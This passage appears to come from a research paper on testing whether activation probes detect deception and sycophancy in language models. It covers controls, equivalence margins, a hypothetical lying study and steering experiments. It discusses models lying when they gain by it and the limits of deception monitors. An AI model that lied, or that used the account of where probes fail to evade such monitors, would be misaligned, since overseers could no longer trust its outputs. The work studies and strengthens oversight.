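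The margin should depend on how much a gain in AUROC would be worth. If the scores follow normal distributions and a monitor may flag 5 per cent of honest responses, it catches about 32 per cent of deceptive responses at an AUROC of 0.80, 36 per cent at 0.82 and 43 per cent at 0.85. A company that would not pay to catch four more of every hundred deceptive responses could set the margin at 0.02.

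A negative result also needs evidence that the test could have found an effect. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), features from language models improved on a simple baseline for predicting brain recordings in 196 of 414 comparisons. None passed the full test, which also required them to beat the best of a set of stricter controls, such as random features and features shifted in time. The method did detect an artificial signal that Jia added to simulated data. However, the best of several noisy controls tends to score well by chance, so a weak real effect could still have failed the full test. This check is most informative when the artificial signal is about as small as the equivalence margin.

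The table matches common claims about probes with the controls they need.

| Claim | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe predicts the behaviour in use | Recent, representative data from the place of use | What it detects, and whether it will work when conditions change |
| It detects something about the response, not the question | Several responses to the same prompt | Length, confidence and style of the response |
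| Activations add to the visible output | A combined baseline of text, length and confidence | Whether a better reader of the text would do as well |
| The selected features are special | Random features, equal in number and activity | Whether the selected features follow a generic factor more closely |
| The probe detects behaviour, not wording | The same vocabulary with different labels, and new wording with the same label | Instructions or situations that accompany the behaviour |
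| An internal measure predicts safety beyond capability | Adjustment over a range of reliabilities, with intervals by developer | Abilities that the capability score omits |
| The probe adds nothing useful | An equivalence margin and an artificial signal | Gains smaller than the margin |
| The model uses what the probe detects | Interventions, compared with equally large edits in other directions | Whether the model uses it without the intervention |

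### An invented deception study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe can distinguish a model's lies from its other responses. All the responses come from one model, so capability is constant, but situation, length, confidence and style can vary.

The researcher writes 300 scenarios in which the model could gain by lying but is not told to lie. The scenarios are grouped into 30 families of ten, such as selling a used car or reporting on unfinished work. The model responds 20 times to each scenario, which gives 6,000 responses. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model reliably answers when it has nothing to gain.

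Suppose a researcher samples 20 responses from a model in each of 300 scenarios. The model always lies in 12 scenarios, never lies in 108, and lies 7 times out of 20 in each of the other 180. That makes 1,500 lies and 4,500 honest responses, or 6.75 million pairs of one lie and one honest response. Only 180 × 7 × 13 = 16,380 of those pairs, about 0.24 per cent, come from the same scenario. The pooled AUROC therefore almost entirely compares responses from different scenarios, so the researcher needs the within-scenario AUROC as well.

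The researcher trains the probe on 24 families and tests it on the other six, then repeats this until every family has been in the test set. The baseline combines response length, average token probability and the score of a text classifier that reads both the scenario and the response. The researcher sets a margin of 0.02 for the gain in within-scenario AUROC and calculates intervals by resampling families. To check the method, they add a weak artificial signal to the activations of lies in a copy of the data and confirm that the analysis detects it.

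Suppose the pooled AUROC is 0.88. The result could still take several forms.

| Within-scenario AUROC | Gain over the baseline | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (0.47 to 0.53) | 0.000 (−0.010 to 0.010) | The probe recognises situations in which the model tends to lie, but not the lies themselves |
| 0.72 (0.69 to 0.75) | 0.004 (−0.008 to 0.016) | The probe detects something about the response, but the visible output contains practically the same information |
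| 0.72 (0.69 to 0.75) | 0.050 (0.030 to 0.070) | The activations add information that the baseline lacks |
| 0.72 (0.69 to 0.75) | 0.020 (−0.020 to 0.060) | The study cannot tell whether the activations add anything useful |

With the first result, a company could still use the probe to choose which conversations a person should read. With the second, the probe might be worth running because it takes less computing power than the text classifier. With the last, more data is needed, and new families would help more than further responses to the same scenarios. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many families.

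A gain of 0.05 would be good evidence for the property view, but the probe might still detect something that accompanies lying, such as an effort to persuade. The researcher could check this by running the probe on honest responses in which the model argues hard for its position. If these score as high as the lies, the probe probably detects persuasion.

Length needs separate treatment because lying may affect it, so comparing only responses of equal final length would risk over-adjustment or collider bias. The researcher could instead score every response after its first 30 tokens, so that all the scored texts are equally long. A high AUROC could not then come from the number of tokens, though the probe might still detect that the model was about to write a long answer.

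Results on the held-out families may also change the interpretation. Suppose the probe's within-scenario AUROC is 0.72 on new scenarios from its training families but only 0.55 on new families. It has then probably learned how the model lies about used cars and unfinished work, and the researcher should not expect it to recognise lies in general.

### Whether interventions settle the question

Changing activations and observing the effect on behaviour avoids some of the problems with correlations, because the researcher decides what to change. However, the direction and layer used to detect a behaviour may be poor choices for intervening on it.

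Bajwa and Poesio searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the one where a probe best detected each of three behaviours. They also searched for the block of five neighbouring layers where steering had the largest effect.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

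The best detection layer matched the steering block only for deception. For the other behaviours, detection worked best nine or ten layers later. One explanation is that the model uses the information early and that later layers contain a clearer trace of the result. But an edit at layer 20 has only 12 layers left in which to affect the output, so earlier edits could have a larger effect even if the model still used the information later. The best detection layer is also sometimes barely better than others. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the training data.

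Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers by the model's judgement, not its conduct. They gave the model a transcript of an honest assistant, steered the activations of that transcript, and asked the model whether the assistant had been deceptive. They then measured

effect = (D_steered − D_honest) / (D_deceptive − D_honest)

where D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". An effect of 1 means that steering moved the model's judgement of an honest transcript as far as replacing it with a deceptive one would. They used the same method for the other two behaviours.

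To measure conduct, they had the steered model write responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate them from 1 to 10. The two measures often disagreed. On unfamiliar conversations about high stakes, the strongest steering had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, but the rating of its responses rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On unfamiliar sycophancy data, one setting moved the judgement in the wrong direction, by −0.92, while the sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to 9.42 and the responses became much less coherent. Each rating is an average over only 24 responses, and nobody checked the ratings against human ones, but the disagreement is too large to ignore. Steering can evidently change what a model reports about a text without similarly changing what it does.

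Detecting a property and steering it can require different directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose one unit of deception adds (1, 0) to the activation and one unit of uncertainty adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe whose output changes with deception but not with uncertainty needs the weights (0.8, −0.6), because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But adding (0.8, −0.6) to the activation adds 1.25 units of deception and removes 0.75 units of uncertainty. Steering with the probe's weights therefore also makes the model more certain, so either factor could be responsible if the model's behaviour changes.

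Interventions therefore need controls for generic factors too. A researcher could steer by the same amount along directions for confidence, difficulty and unrelated subjects, such as the cats and weather that Fomin and colleagues used. They could also remove the part of the deception direction that overlaps with confidence and check whether the rest still changes the behaviour. In the example, steering along (1, 0) would change deception without changing uncertainty, but finding that direction requires knowing how the model represents both.

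Bajwa and Poesio steered only examples that did not already show the behaviour. Their tests can therefore show whether a direction induces deception, but not whether the model relies on that direction when it deceives without steering. Testing for that reliance would require removing the direction while the model is lying and checking whether it then tells the truth.
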